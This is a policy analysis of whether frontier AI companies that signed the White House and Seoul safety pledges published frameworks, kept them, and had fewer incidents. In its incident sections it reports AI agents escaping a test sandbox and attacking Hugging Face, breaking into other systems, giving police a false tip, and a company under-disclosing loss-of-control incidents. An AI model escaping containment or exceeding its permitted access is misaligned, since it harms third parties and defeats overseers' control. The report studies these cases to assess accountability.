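Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four joined later. The research organisation METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks their frameworks. The table combines METR's earlier counts with its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as it stood in December 2025.

| Framework | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | – |
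| Published between the summit and March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Partial document | IBM, Samsung | – |
| None | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Twelve of the 20 signers had a framework, six had none, and two had something short of a full one. Of those two, IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts these two companies among the eight signers that broke the promise.

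At most twelve companies met the deadline. In March 2025, METR listed xAI's framework only as a draft. NVIDIA may have been late, because an earlier version of METR's list showed it without a framework.

Little had changed by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework, well over a year after the deadline.

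### Did signing lead companies to publish?

The timing suggests that the deadline in the Seoul commitments pushed companies to publish safety frameworks. When the sixteen companies signed, only three had a detailed policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Seven of the other thirteen had published a framework by March 2025. METR (2025) counted twelve frameworks in all that month, nine of them new since the signing ten months earlier, and its list still had the same twelve in December.

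This is better evidence of a causal effect than anything available for the White House commitments. But the European Union was preparing its own rules for advanced AI at the time, and a company that expected to need a framework might have written one anyway. Some developers will also write one without being asked, as the three companies that already had frameworks did. The effect is also only on disclosure, not on how carefully companies handled their models.

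Signers published all twelve frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) name Alibaba and DeepSeek as developers that neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. At face value, 60% of signers kept the promise, and no comparable non-signer published a framework.

But nationality explains the difference at least as well as signing. Three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed and published nothing. No Chinese developer has a framework, whether or not it signed, while twelve of the seventeen signers from other countries do. A fair test would need non-Chinese developers that build equally advanced models and did not sign, and there are hardly any. Apple signed the White House commitments but not the Seoul ones, and it is not on METR's list of frameworks. However, it is not a leading developer of frontier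 models.

Alibaba and DeepSeek have also made a pledge. Both companies, along with Zhipu, signed AI safety commitments published in 2024 by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Signers promised to evaluate their models for safety and reliability, simulate attacks on their infrastructure, and assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk fields. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers dismissed as "generic" the commitments it credited to companies without frameworks. Even so, the comparison is between companies with different pledges. Binding rules in China also require the Chinese companies to remove illegal AI-generated content and report it to the authorities.

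### The AI Safety Index by signing status

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For its index, seven outside experts grade companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies, seven of which signed the Seoul commitments. The table groups the companies by whether they signed and whether they published a safety framework. The last column shows the letter grades as numbers, from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

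| Group | Companies | Average overall score | Average for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers with a framework | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | 1.78 | 1.94 |
| Signers without one | Mistral, Z.ai | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Non-signers | Alibaba, DeepSeek | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Signers that published no framework scored about the same as non-signers. The signers' overall lead (1.45 against 0.67) comes entirely from companies that published one, and mostly from Anthropic (2.66), OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), which had frameworks before Seoul. Mistral signed but had the lowest score of the nine companies, 0.33. Z.ai and Alibaba are the most closely matched pair, since both are Chinese and only Z.ai signed, and they scored 0.88 and 0.87.

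Chance could also explain the overall gap. If someone picked two of the nine companies at random and called them non-signers, there would be a one-in-six chance that the other seven would lead by at least this much.

Part of the gap follows from how the index works. Signing the Seoul commitments is one of its indicators, and companies can improve their scores by answering the institute's survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, but neither of the two non-signers did. The institute also warns that it cannot easily tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

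Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Those concerns may explain why no company scored above a C+. They matter less for comparing companies, unless the reviewers favour those that talk about risk as they do. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, which customers can inspect and fit with their own safety controls. This is a fair objection to some indicators, but openness did not prevent Mistral from publishing the framework it had promised.

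The index offers little evidence that signers are improving faster than non-signers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July, covered seven of the same companies. Over the following year, the six signers' average score rose by 0.07, while the score of DeepSeek, the only non-signer, rose by 0.10. Five of the six signers improved, but xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. The score changes cannot show the effect of signing, because the institute changed some of its indicators and both editions came out after the companies had signed.

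### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the Paris deadline with a document that committed it to very little. Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management group SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They drew the criteria from practices in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave partial credit for partial coverage.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, so its third place deserves some caution. The three companies that had frameworks before the Seoul summit averaged 29%, and the other nine averaged 16%. As with the White House commitments and the American utilities, the companies that were ahead before anyone signed did best.

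These percentages measure the frameworks against a deliberately demanding standard chosen by Stelling and colleagues, not how much of the Seoul promise a company kept. Nuclear engineers, by comparison, have had decades to develop their standards. A company that combined the best provision from each of the twelve frameworks would score only 54%. But that is three times the median, so most companies could score much higher by copying what competitors have already published.

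Several of the criteria do correspond closely to what the companies promised in Seoul:

- **Thresholds.** Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could verify. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without stating what would count.
- **Decisions.** Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to develop or release a model. This was the strongest part of their decision-making rules.
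- **Stopping.** Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development, where the Seoul text is firm.
- **Loss of control.** The median score was 6% for measures to keep a model from escaping human control. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

Where companies give figures, the figures vary widely. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic, in a separate document written to comply with new laws, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Two companies could each keep risks below their own thresholds and still accept very different dangers.

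The ranking also depends on what the grader counts. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework is more explicit about how a model could cause a catastrophe. They note that AI Lab Watch, a rating that also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Graders who work only from the text can overrate a company that writes a good framework but doesn't follow it.

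### Did signers do what their frameworks said?

The clearest documented lapse is xAI's. Its framework committed it to sharing the results of its safety evaluations, but Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish such results. They add that Grok 4's performance on hacking tests exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework from February. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, issued in August. The draft was not binding, but removing a threshold after a model has exceeded it defeats the threshold's purpose.

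Stanford researchers criticised Google for publishing its documents for Gemini 2.5 late, but it is less clear whether the delay broke Google's commitments. Signers promised to be transparent about how they carried out their commitments, but the Seoul text does not say how soon after a release they must publish. A company can therefore release a model to the public before publishing safety information about it and still argue that it has broken no promise.

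The companies' own accounts are more favourable. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that most of the measures in their frameworks were fully in operation, while the institute's index lists OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as in progress. Nobody outside the companies has checked these answers. OpenAI also said it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

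The best evidence on the other side is that Anthropic, a signer, restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. The Future of Life Institute cites Mythos as a system whose developer judged it too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Restricting a powerful model costs a company sales, and it is the kind of caution that the Seoul signers had promised. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds.

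Anthropic showed good judgement in restricting Mythos, but the decision is weak evidence that the pledge or the company's voluntary framework caused it. The restriction was a precaution against hacking, and Anthropic's main framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets no threshold for hacking ability. The document that the company wrote to comply with new laws does cover hacking.

No comparable record exists for Alibaba or DeepSeek. Neither has published thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether either company has ever released or held back a model that should have triggered stronger safeguards.

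### How companies rewrote their promises

A signer can also avoid breaking its framework by changing it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Stelling and colleagues documented other changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

| Company | What became weaker |
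|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | It dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and "may" notify law enforcement of a threat where it had promised to do so immediately |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | It may justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models, and it removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
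| Anthropic, February 2026 | It replaced binding promises to act alone with recommendations for the whole industry |
| Meta, by June 2026 | It weakened its promise to pause |

Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism because its policy had been the model for the others. One reviewer judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Under version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic no longer promises to stop on its own, and whether it will consider a pause depends partly on its competitors. The previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

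There is a serious argument for making a pause conditional on other companies pausing too. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum's point that fixed thresholds can put a careful company at a disadvantage while others carry on with weaker safeguards. The careful company would then lose its influence, and the danger would remain. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause, but only if the other leading developers stopped too, under terms that everyone could verify. But if companies measure themselves against each other, one company that lowers its standards lowers the standard for all of them. A promise to stop only if others stop is also narrower than the Seoul commitment, which has no such condition.

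The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. Anthropic did better by that rule than its critics might suggest. Stelling and colleagues found that it had published extensive reasons for version 3.0 of its framework, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their wording without clear justification.

Some revisions expanded the companies' commitments. Google DeepMind's latest framework covers more dangers, including manipulation, misaligned models and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. Meta has promised to publish a description of how it intends its models to behave, and Anthropic now reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Overall, the frameworks have become fuller, but the promises to stop have become weaker. The effect on safety depends on how the companies use the discretion they have kept.

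Frequent changes also make it harder to judge whether a company kept its word. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. A fair assessment has to use the version in force when the company released each model, because otherwise a company that rewrites a promise just before breaking it will look compliant.

None of these revisions shows that signers behave worse than non-signers. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a promise to pause, so they had none to weaken. Enforcement against false privacy promises has the same limitation as a comparison, because only companies that made promises can face it.

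### Why the law limits later comparisons

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a framework, whether or not they signed the Seoul commitments. The framework must cover even models the company uses only internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 also impose duties on developers. The EU's AI law binds developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, whether or not they sign its code of practice.

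These laws make it much harder to compare signers with non-signers. If a large non-signer publishes a framework in 2027, the gap between the two groups will shrink, even if the Seoul commitments had an effect. If a signer improves its framework, the law may be the reason. The Future of Life Institute observes that the leading companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Companies prepare for a law before it applies, so some changes from late 2025 may not be due to the pledge.

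The law could also explain part of the weakening. Before 2026, a company that broke a firm promise in its framework risked mainly embarrassment. In California it now risks a fine, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will". Signers started with the most detailed promises, so they had the most to tone down. A researcher who compared wording before and after 2026 could therefore find that signers' promises had weakened relative to non-signers' and wrongly blame the pledge.

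Anthropic keeps its voluntary safety policy alongside the one it wrote for legal compliance, and each covers things the other leaves out. Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. A later study that graded whichever document was stronger would mix what the company chose to promise with what the law required.

The period from May 2024 to late 2025 is therefore the cleanest one for studying whether the pledge led companies to publish frameworks, but it contains very few non-signers. The new laws may make it easier to study companies' conduct. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York's law sets a general limit of 72 hours. These duties apply whether or not a developer signed in Seoul, so if the states release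 enough detail, researchers will be able to compare incidents at signers and non-signers without relying on what each company chooses to disclose.

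## Have AI signers had fewer incidents and enforcement actions?

No published study appears to have tested whether AI developers that signed a pledge later had fewer incidents than non-signers. The public record can't settle the question either, because it covers large American developers, nearly all of them signers, far better than other developers. Signing doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, although OpenAI had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments.

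### Where the data come from

Most data on AI incidents come from news coverage. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three public databases and found 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, where editors select the cases. The other 6,129 came from an OECD database that groups news reports into events.

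News coverage favours some kinds of harm over others. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that journalists tend to pick up surprising or controversial events, and that people submit only a very small fraction of those stories to the AI Incident Database. Almost all the submitted stories are in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) points out that gradual harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report.

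The databases also mix very different products. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) ranks Tesla first among companies using AI systems, with 39 incidents, and Facebook second, with 36. Tesla signed neither AI pledge and Facebook's owner, Meta, signed both, but comparing cars with a social network doesn't show whether signing had any effect.

Official reports would be more complete, but the public may never see them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the European Union's AI law does not require authorities to publish or combine the incident reports they receive. The California and New York laws don't require publication either, and they cover only a few developers and the most serious events.

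Publicly traded American companies must also disclose material risks in filings to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against these filings. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. They reported fewer than 2% of the actual incidents. Because the filings are for investors, they can omit harms that cost the company nothing.

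Counts of voluntarily disclosed incidents are biased against more careful developers, because a company that spends more on detecting misuse will find more of it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists this among the problems with using OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures. The counts can also be incomplete. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

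### Why raw counts favour small and obscure companies

Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count mixes together. In simplified form:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{use} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{chance that a harm is recorded}$$

Only the middle term measures how safe a product is. Suppose that two chatbots each harm one user in a million. The first has a billion users, and the databases record 20% of its harms. The second has 20 million users and gets less press, so they record only 5%. The first chatbot will have 200 recorded incidents and the second will have one. Even after dividing by users, the first will appear four times as dangerous, because the databases record four times the share of its harms.

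A single database entry can also represent one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but estimated that the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. One of the twelve drew on OpenAI's own statement about its users. A developer that never looked for such cases, or never published its findings, would have added nothing to the total.

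### The main cases, by pledge

The table lists prominent cases since 2024 at seven developers. It is not a complete count.

| Developer | Signed White House? | Signed Seoul? | Main incidents and official actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Italian privacy fine, December 2024, later annulled; lawsuits by at least eight states over harm to ChatGPT users; break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026; California lawsuit, November 2026 |
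| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | False tip to Philadelphia police and access to paywalled vote data in Georgia, both reported in October 2026 |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Gemini chatbot told a student to die, November 2024 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | $25 billion privacy ruling in New Mexico, October 2026, over much older conduct |
| Apple | Yes | No | False news alerts written by its AI, December 2024 |
| xAI | No | Yes | Sexualised images made with Grok; British, Californian and EU investigations, January 2026 |
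| DeepSeek | No | No | Italian order to stop processing users' data, January 2025; Berlin regulator's complaint to app stores, June 2025 |

OpenAI, which signed both pledges, has the longest entry, but it also has one of the most widely used products, and many journalists and lawyers watch the company. None of the other three companies that signed both has a longer entry than xAI, which signed one, or DeepSeek, which signed neither.

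The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the most serious case in the table that concerns control of the AI itself. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment. About 700 of them attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's account of the state's complaint. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

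Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August telling it to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). California announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November, seeking court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices and penalties of $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

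The number of official actions depends on how a researcher counts this event. Allmendinger and colleagues would count the break-in and any resulting lawsuits as a single incident. Someone who counted every state that had written to the company or sued it would get sixteen actions, even though a letter asking a company to keep its records is not an enforcement action.

The Grok case began around the end of 2025, when users of X used the chatbot to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them undressed or in revealing clothing. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12, 2026, followed by California's attorney general on January 14 and the European Commission on January 26. These investigations started within weeks because the images appeared in public on a large social network. A small company whose app produced the same images in private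 might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### The same regulator, a signer and a non-signer

OpenAI and DeepSeek are the closest to a matched pair in the table because Italy's data-protection authority acted against both. It blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI made changes that allowed the service to return about four weeks later. In January 2025 it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company argued that European law did not apply to it. That June, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful because it sent users' data to China.

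OpenAI was the more cooperative of the two, but the pledges cannot explain this, because it had signed neither when it made those changes. The Italian authority's €15 million fine against OpenAI also came from the investigation opened in March 2023, four months before the White House commitments, so a researcher who sorted cases by penalty date would wrongly attribute the fine to conduct after signing. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, so researchers also have to state how they count penalties that courts overturn.

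### Dividing by users or by models

A private lawsuit shows how easily a ranking can change. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other organisations, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, of failing to control their AI. It opens with five events in which agents acted without human control. Three involved OpenAI: the Hugging Face break-in, an attempt to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico, and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. The other two were Anthropic's cases in Philadelphia and Georgia.

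There are no reliable user or model totals to divide these counts by, because companies define users and models differently and no outsider audits their numbers. The table therefore assumes wide ranges of 800 million to 1.2 billion users for OpenAI, 50 to 200 million for Anthropic, and five to ten models released by each.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Worse record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events named | 3 | 2 | OpenAI |
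| Events per 100 million users | 0.25 to 0.38 | 1 to 4 | Anthropic |
| Events per model released | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Unclear |

OpenAI has the worse record by raw count, Anthropic has the worse record per user, and their ranges overlap per model. Users are also the wrong divisor for the Hugging Face break-in, which happened in a test that involved no customers. The hours that agents spent running with a possible route to the internet would be a better divisor, but developers do not publish comparable figures.

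### Did the pledges cover these events?

Both pledges are relevant to the Hugging Face break-in. White House signers promised to test whether their models could help with hacking, and Seoul signers promised to keep severe risks below thresholds they had set. OpenAI's agents escaped during tests of their hacking abilities, the kind of testing the White House commitments called for. A developer that never ran such tests would have avoided this incident but known less about the model it was about to release. The break-in is strong evidence of poor control, but it does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke the Seoul commitments, because the damage was far below what OpenAI's safety framework defines as severe harm.

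The other cases are less closely related to what the pledges cover. The Seoul commitments concern severe risks, so they did not cover xAI's sexualised images. The White House commitments mention protecting children, but xAI never signed them. The lawsuits over ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users overlap with the White House promise to study harms to society, but that promise is too vague for anyone to tell whether a particular conversation broke it. The data-protection cases mostly concern duties that European law imposes on every company.

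The case most closely tied to a promise in a safety framework is an accusation by the Midas Project, a campaign group. It accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments the company had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). California's law now gives such commitments legal force, whether or not the developer signed in Seoul.

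### Did prosecutors cite them?

Prosecutors have relied on what OpenAI told its customers and the public. In the opening paragraphs of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading people with assurances about close monitoring and secure test environments, and of not following its own internal policies. Those paragraphs do not mention either pledge.

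Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over deaths and other harms that it links to ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's 83-page *Complaint* (2026) mentions neither pledge. It cites OpenAI's advertising and a promise to give a safety team 20% of the company's computing power, and alleges that the team received 1% or 2%. It also cites OpenAI's safety framework, alleging that the company spent one week evaluating its GPT-4o model when months of testing were needed. The White House pledge also included a promise to test models before release.

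Four days after the White House announced the commitments, a law firm argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce them, since it can act against companies that break public promises. The FTC's AI cases include companies much smaller than the signers, such as DoNotPay, which sold automated legal help and agreed to pay $193,000 in a settlement. Law360's *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's AI Washing Cases* discusses another case, over a company's claims about the accuracy of its detector of AI-written text. It adds that the White House, in its July 2025 AI plan, told the FTC to drop investigations and orders that relied on unduly burdensome theories of liability. Plain cases of false advertising presumably remain unaffected.

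Those two federal cases were against companies that had signed neither pledge, while the state lawsuits over chatbots and runaway agents were against OpenAI, which had signed both. The result of comparing signers with non-signers could therefore depend on which regulator's cases are counted, and neither group of cases is a fair sample of how AI companies behave.

### What a proper study would need

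A researcher could start with the data released by Allmendinger and colleagues, which identify the companies that provided or used the AI system in each incident, then add the dates on which companies signed and compare incidents before and after. But for 865 of the 1,901 incidents the team matched to company filings, it had no date for when the harm began and used the date in the database instead. An incident from before a pledge could therefore be counted as one from after it.

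A larger obstacle is the lack of a stable period before signing to use as a baseline. ChatGPT had been public for less than eight months when OpenAI signed the White House commitments, and DeepSeek's chatbot became widely known only in 2025. The chemical accident studies had years of legally required reports from thousands of plants. An AI study would have a few developers whose products changed greatly after they signed, and incident records that depend on which developers the English-language press covered.

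## Which features of a pledge go with a real difference?

AI pledges are too few and too recent to show which rules make a pledge work. Environmental programmes have existed for decades and vary widely in strictness, so researchers can compare them. Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, combined 103 studies of 23 programmes. They found that programmes with higher "governance quality", meaning more rigorous internal rules and procedures, did more to improve their members' environmental performance. These programmes also did more for members' financial performance, which gives companies a reason to join a strict programme.

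This finding supports strict rules in general, but it is weaker evidence for any particular rule, because the 103 studies cover only 23 sets of rules and a programme that checks its members carefully probably also sets them clear standards. Strict programmes may also attract different companies. Tashman, Flankova and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Firms Participate in Voluntary Environmental Programs?*, describe strictness as a trade-off for companies, because it affects a programme's effectiveness and legitimacy but also the cost of joining. A company that expects to fail an inspection has good reason to stay out, so the members of a strict programme can perform better than other companies even if the programme did not improve them.

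*The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs* compares the rules of more than 400 programmes and explains why a pledge needs both demanding standards and a way to enforce them. Members can ignore even a demanding standard if monitoring is weak, and a programme with a weak standard can claim as much success as a better one while requiring little of its members. The paper does not measure how much members polluted.

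### Third-party verification

Verification is the feature with the most evidence behind it. Darnall and Sides pooled several studies and found that non-participants slightly outperformed participants overall, but outperformed members of programmes that let companies monitor themselves by 24%. That figure comes from only some of the studies, so the direction of the difference is more informative than its size.

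Toffel's *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* uses data on thousands of American factories to evaluate ISO 14001, an environmental management standard whose adopters are certified by outside auditors. Companies that adopted the standard were already performing better than others, and they improved further afterwards. Earlier evaluations of programmes without independent checks had found no such pattern, and Toffel suggests that certification may be necessary for such programmes to work. But the size and significance of the results varied substantially with the comparison group and the measure of performance.

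Other studies of ISO 14001 also found benefits. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining improved compliance with government regulations. In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2016) found a significant reduction in toxic releases among the 10% of transport equipment makers with the highest releases. Using verification to admit only clean companies makes membership a more reliable signal, but if heavy polluters have the most to gain, it also leaves out the companies that most need to improve.

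The main evidence against outside verification making a difference comes from Responsible Care, where adding outside certification had no significant effect on members' accidents or emissions. Changing a rule within one programme tests verification better than comparing programmes that differ in many ways. Certification may work mainly by discouraging poor performers from joining. Companies that adopted ISO 14001 knew they would face an auditor, whereas Responsible Care's members had already joined their trade association for other reasons when certification was added.

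An outside check also needs someone to act on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examines how AI companies responded to 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. For 154 of 179 findings (86%) that pointed to a significant risk, companies had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. They may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, or without crediting the evaluator, so the share they ignored is probably lower. Policymakers took up 40 of 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

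### Precise promises, baselines and deadlines

Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations from their study of the 2023 White House commitments. Each promise should set a specific goal and state what evidence would show that a company had met it. It should suit the kind of company making it. The public should also be able to verify it, for example through a report six months after signing on what the company did about each promise. The researchers note that a 2024 White House pledge against image-based sexual abuse adopted some of these ideas.

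Precision matters because a company can read a vague promise as a description of what it already does. Two cases fit this explanation. Signers of the AI Elections Accord did better than non-signers mainly on the images it clearly covered, and banks' coal policies seem to have achieved more than their net-zero pledges. But the accord's signers were almost certainly ahead before they signed, and companies probably find it easiest to be precise about what they already intend to do.

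A baseline is easy to record when a company signs and very hard to reconstruct later, though having one does not make the company change anything.

There is better evidence that deadlines have an effect, as the rush of new safety frameworks after the Seoul summit suggests. But writing a document takes far less effort than changing how a company builds its models, and a deadline as distant as 2050 puts little pressure on a company today.

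### Publishing results and expelling members

Publishing results lets customers, journalists and regulators put pressure on companies that do badly. The evidence so far is mostly about disclosure itself. The Foundation Model Transparency Index led AI developers to reveal more about how they protect their models' weights, but nobody has shown that the protection improved. Publication is still essential for evaluation, because outsiders cannot use confidential assessments like the Global Network Initiative's to compare members.

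Expulsion can deter a company only if it values membership and the organisation is willing to lose a member. None of the studies discussed so far isolates the effect of expulsion. Responsible Care went years without expelling a member for breaking its rules, and the Student Privacy Pledge removed companies only after large breaches. The best evidence that the threat can work is a single case, in which the College Board changed its policy while it was under review.

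### The threat of law

Coglianese and Nash conclude that the most effective voluntary programmes depend on pressure from communities and the threat of regulation, and that effects are usually small even so. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, developed an economic model of how this threat works. The public has to spend time and money to get a law passed, so it campaigns only if the law would achieve enough beyond what companies already do. In simplified form, it campaigns if

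$$B_{\text{law}} - B_{\text{pledge}} > C$$

where $B$ is the benefit to the public and $C$ is the cost of campaigning.

Suppose a law would bring benefits worth 100 and a campaign for it would cost 30. If companies voluntarily deliver benefits worth 70, the law would add only 30, so campaigning is no longer worthwhile. The public gets 70, the same as it would have had from the law after paying for the campaign. Companies avoid the last 30 units of improvement, which are often the most expensive. If the public is poorly organised and a campaign would cost 80, companies need to deliver only 20 to prevent one, so the public gets weaker pledges.

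Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat. Companies released less when membership was higher. The measure is imperfect because members may also press companies as customers and neighbours.

Because non-signers face the same threat, it may improve conduct across an industry without opening a gap that a comparison with signers could detect.

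### Do pledges delay laws or prepare the way for them?

In the model, avoiding a law can leave some people better off and nobody worse off, because both sides save the cost of a political fight. Maxwell and colleagues show that this holds only under certain conditions. In the invented example, the public must be able to tell what companies have delivered. If the public believes it is getting 70 but gets 10, it loses 60 by not campaigning. Verification matters here even if it doesn't improve conduct, because the public can use it to judge whether a law is still worth pursuing.

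In a competing model, de Bettignies and Robinson suggest that companies sometimes profit by lobbying for bad rules and then exceeding them to look like good citizens. Corporate responsibility can raise or lower social welfare in this model, depending on how much it costs companies to influence politics.

Experiments suggest that pledges weaken demand for laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. This is a serious concern for AI pledges, which often aim to include every leading developer.

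Pledges can also give lawmakers a model. California's SB 53 requires safety frameworks like the ones companies had promised in Seoul, and many of the Student Privacy Pledge's principles reappeared in state laws. Once several companies have kept a promise, it is harder for others to call it impossible. But a law that follows a pledge does not prove that the pledge sped it up, and the law might have come sooner without the pledge. The evidence that pledges delay laws is stronger because it comes from experiments, although those measured people's preferences, not whether a legislature would have acted.

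### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The European Union combines a voluntary code of practice with a binding AI law. The law applies to any company that makes a general-purpose AI model available on the EU market. Wan and colleagues explain that a company can sign the code to show that it will use it to comply, or it can demonstrate compliance another way. The code has no penalties of its own, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), but a company that breaks the law can face a fine whether or not it signed. Signers have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports.

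Meta refused to sign the EU code. It scored 31 in the December 2025 transparency index, while the five other companies in the index that had signed the White House commitments, all of which also signed the code, averaged 51. Without IBM, that average falls to 40, and OpenAI scored only four points more than Meta. Refusing the code almost certainly did not cause Meta's low score, because Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report before the code was final. Wan and colleagues found signs that the code was affecting what companies disclosed, but not yet how much. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, helped write the code.

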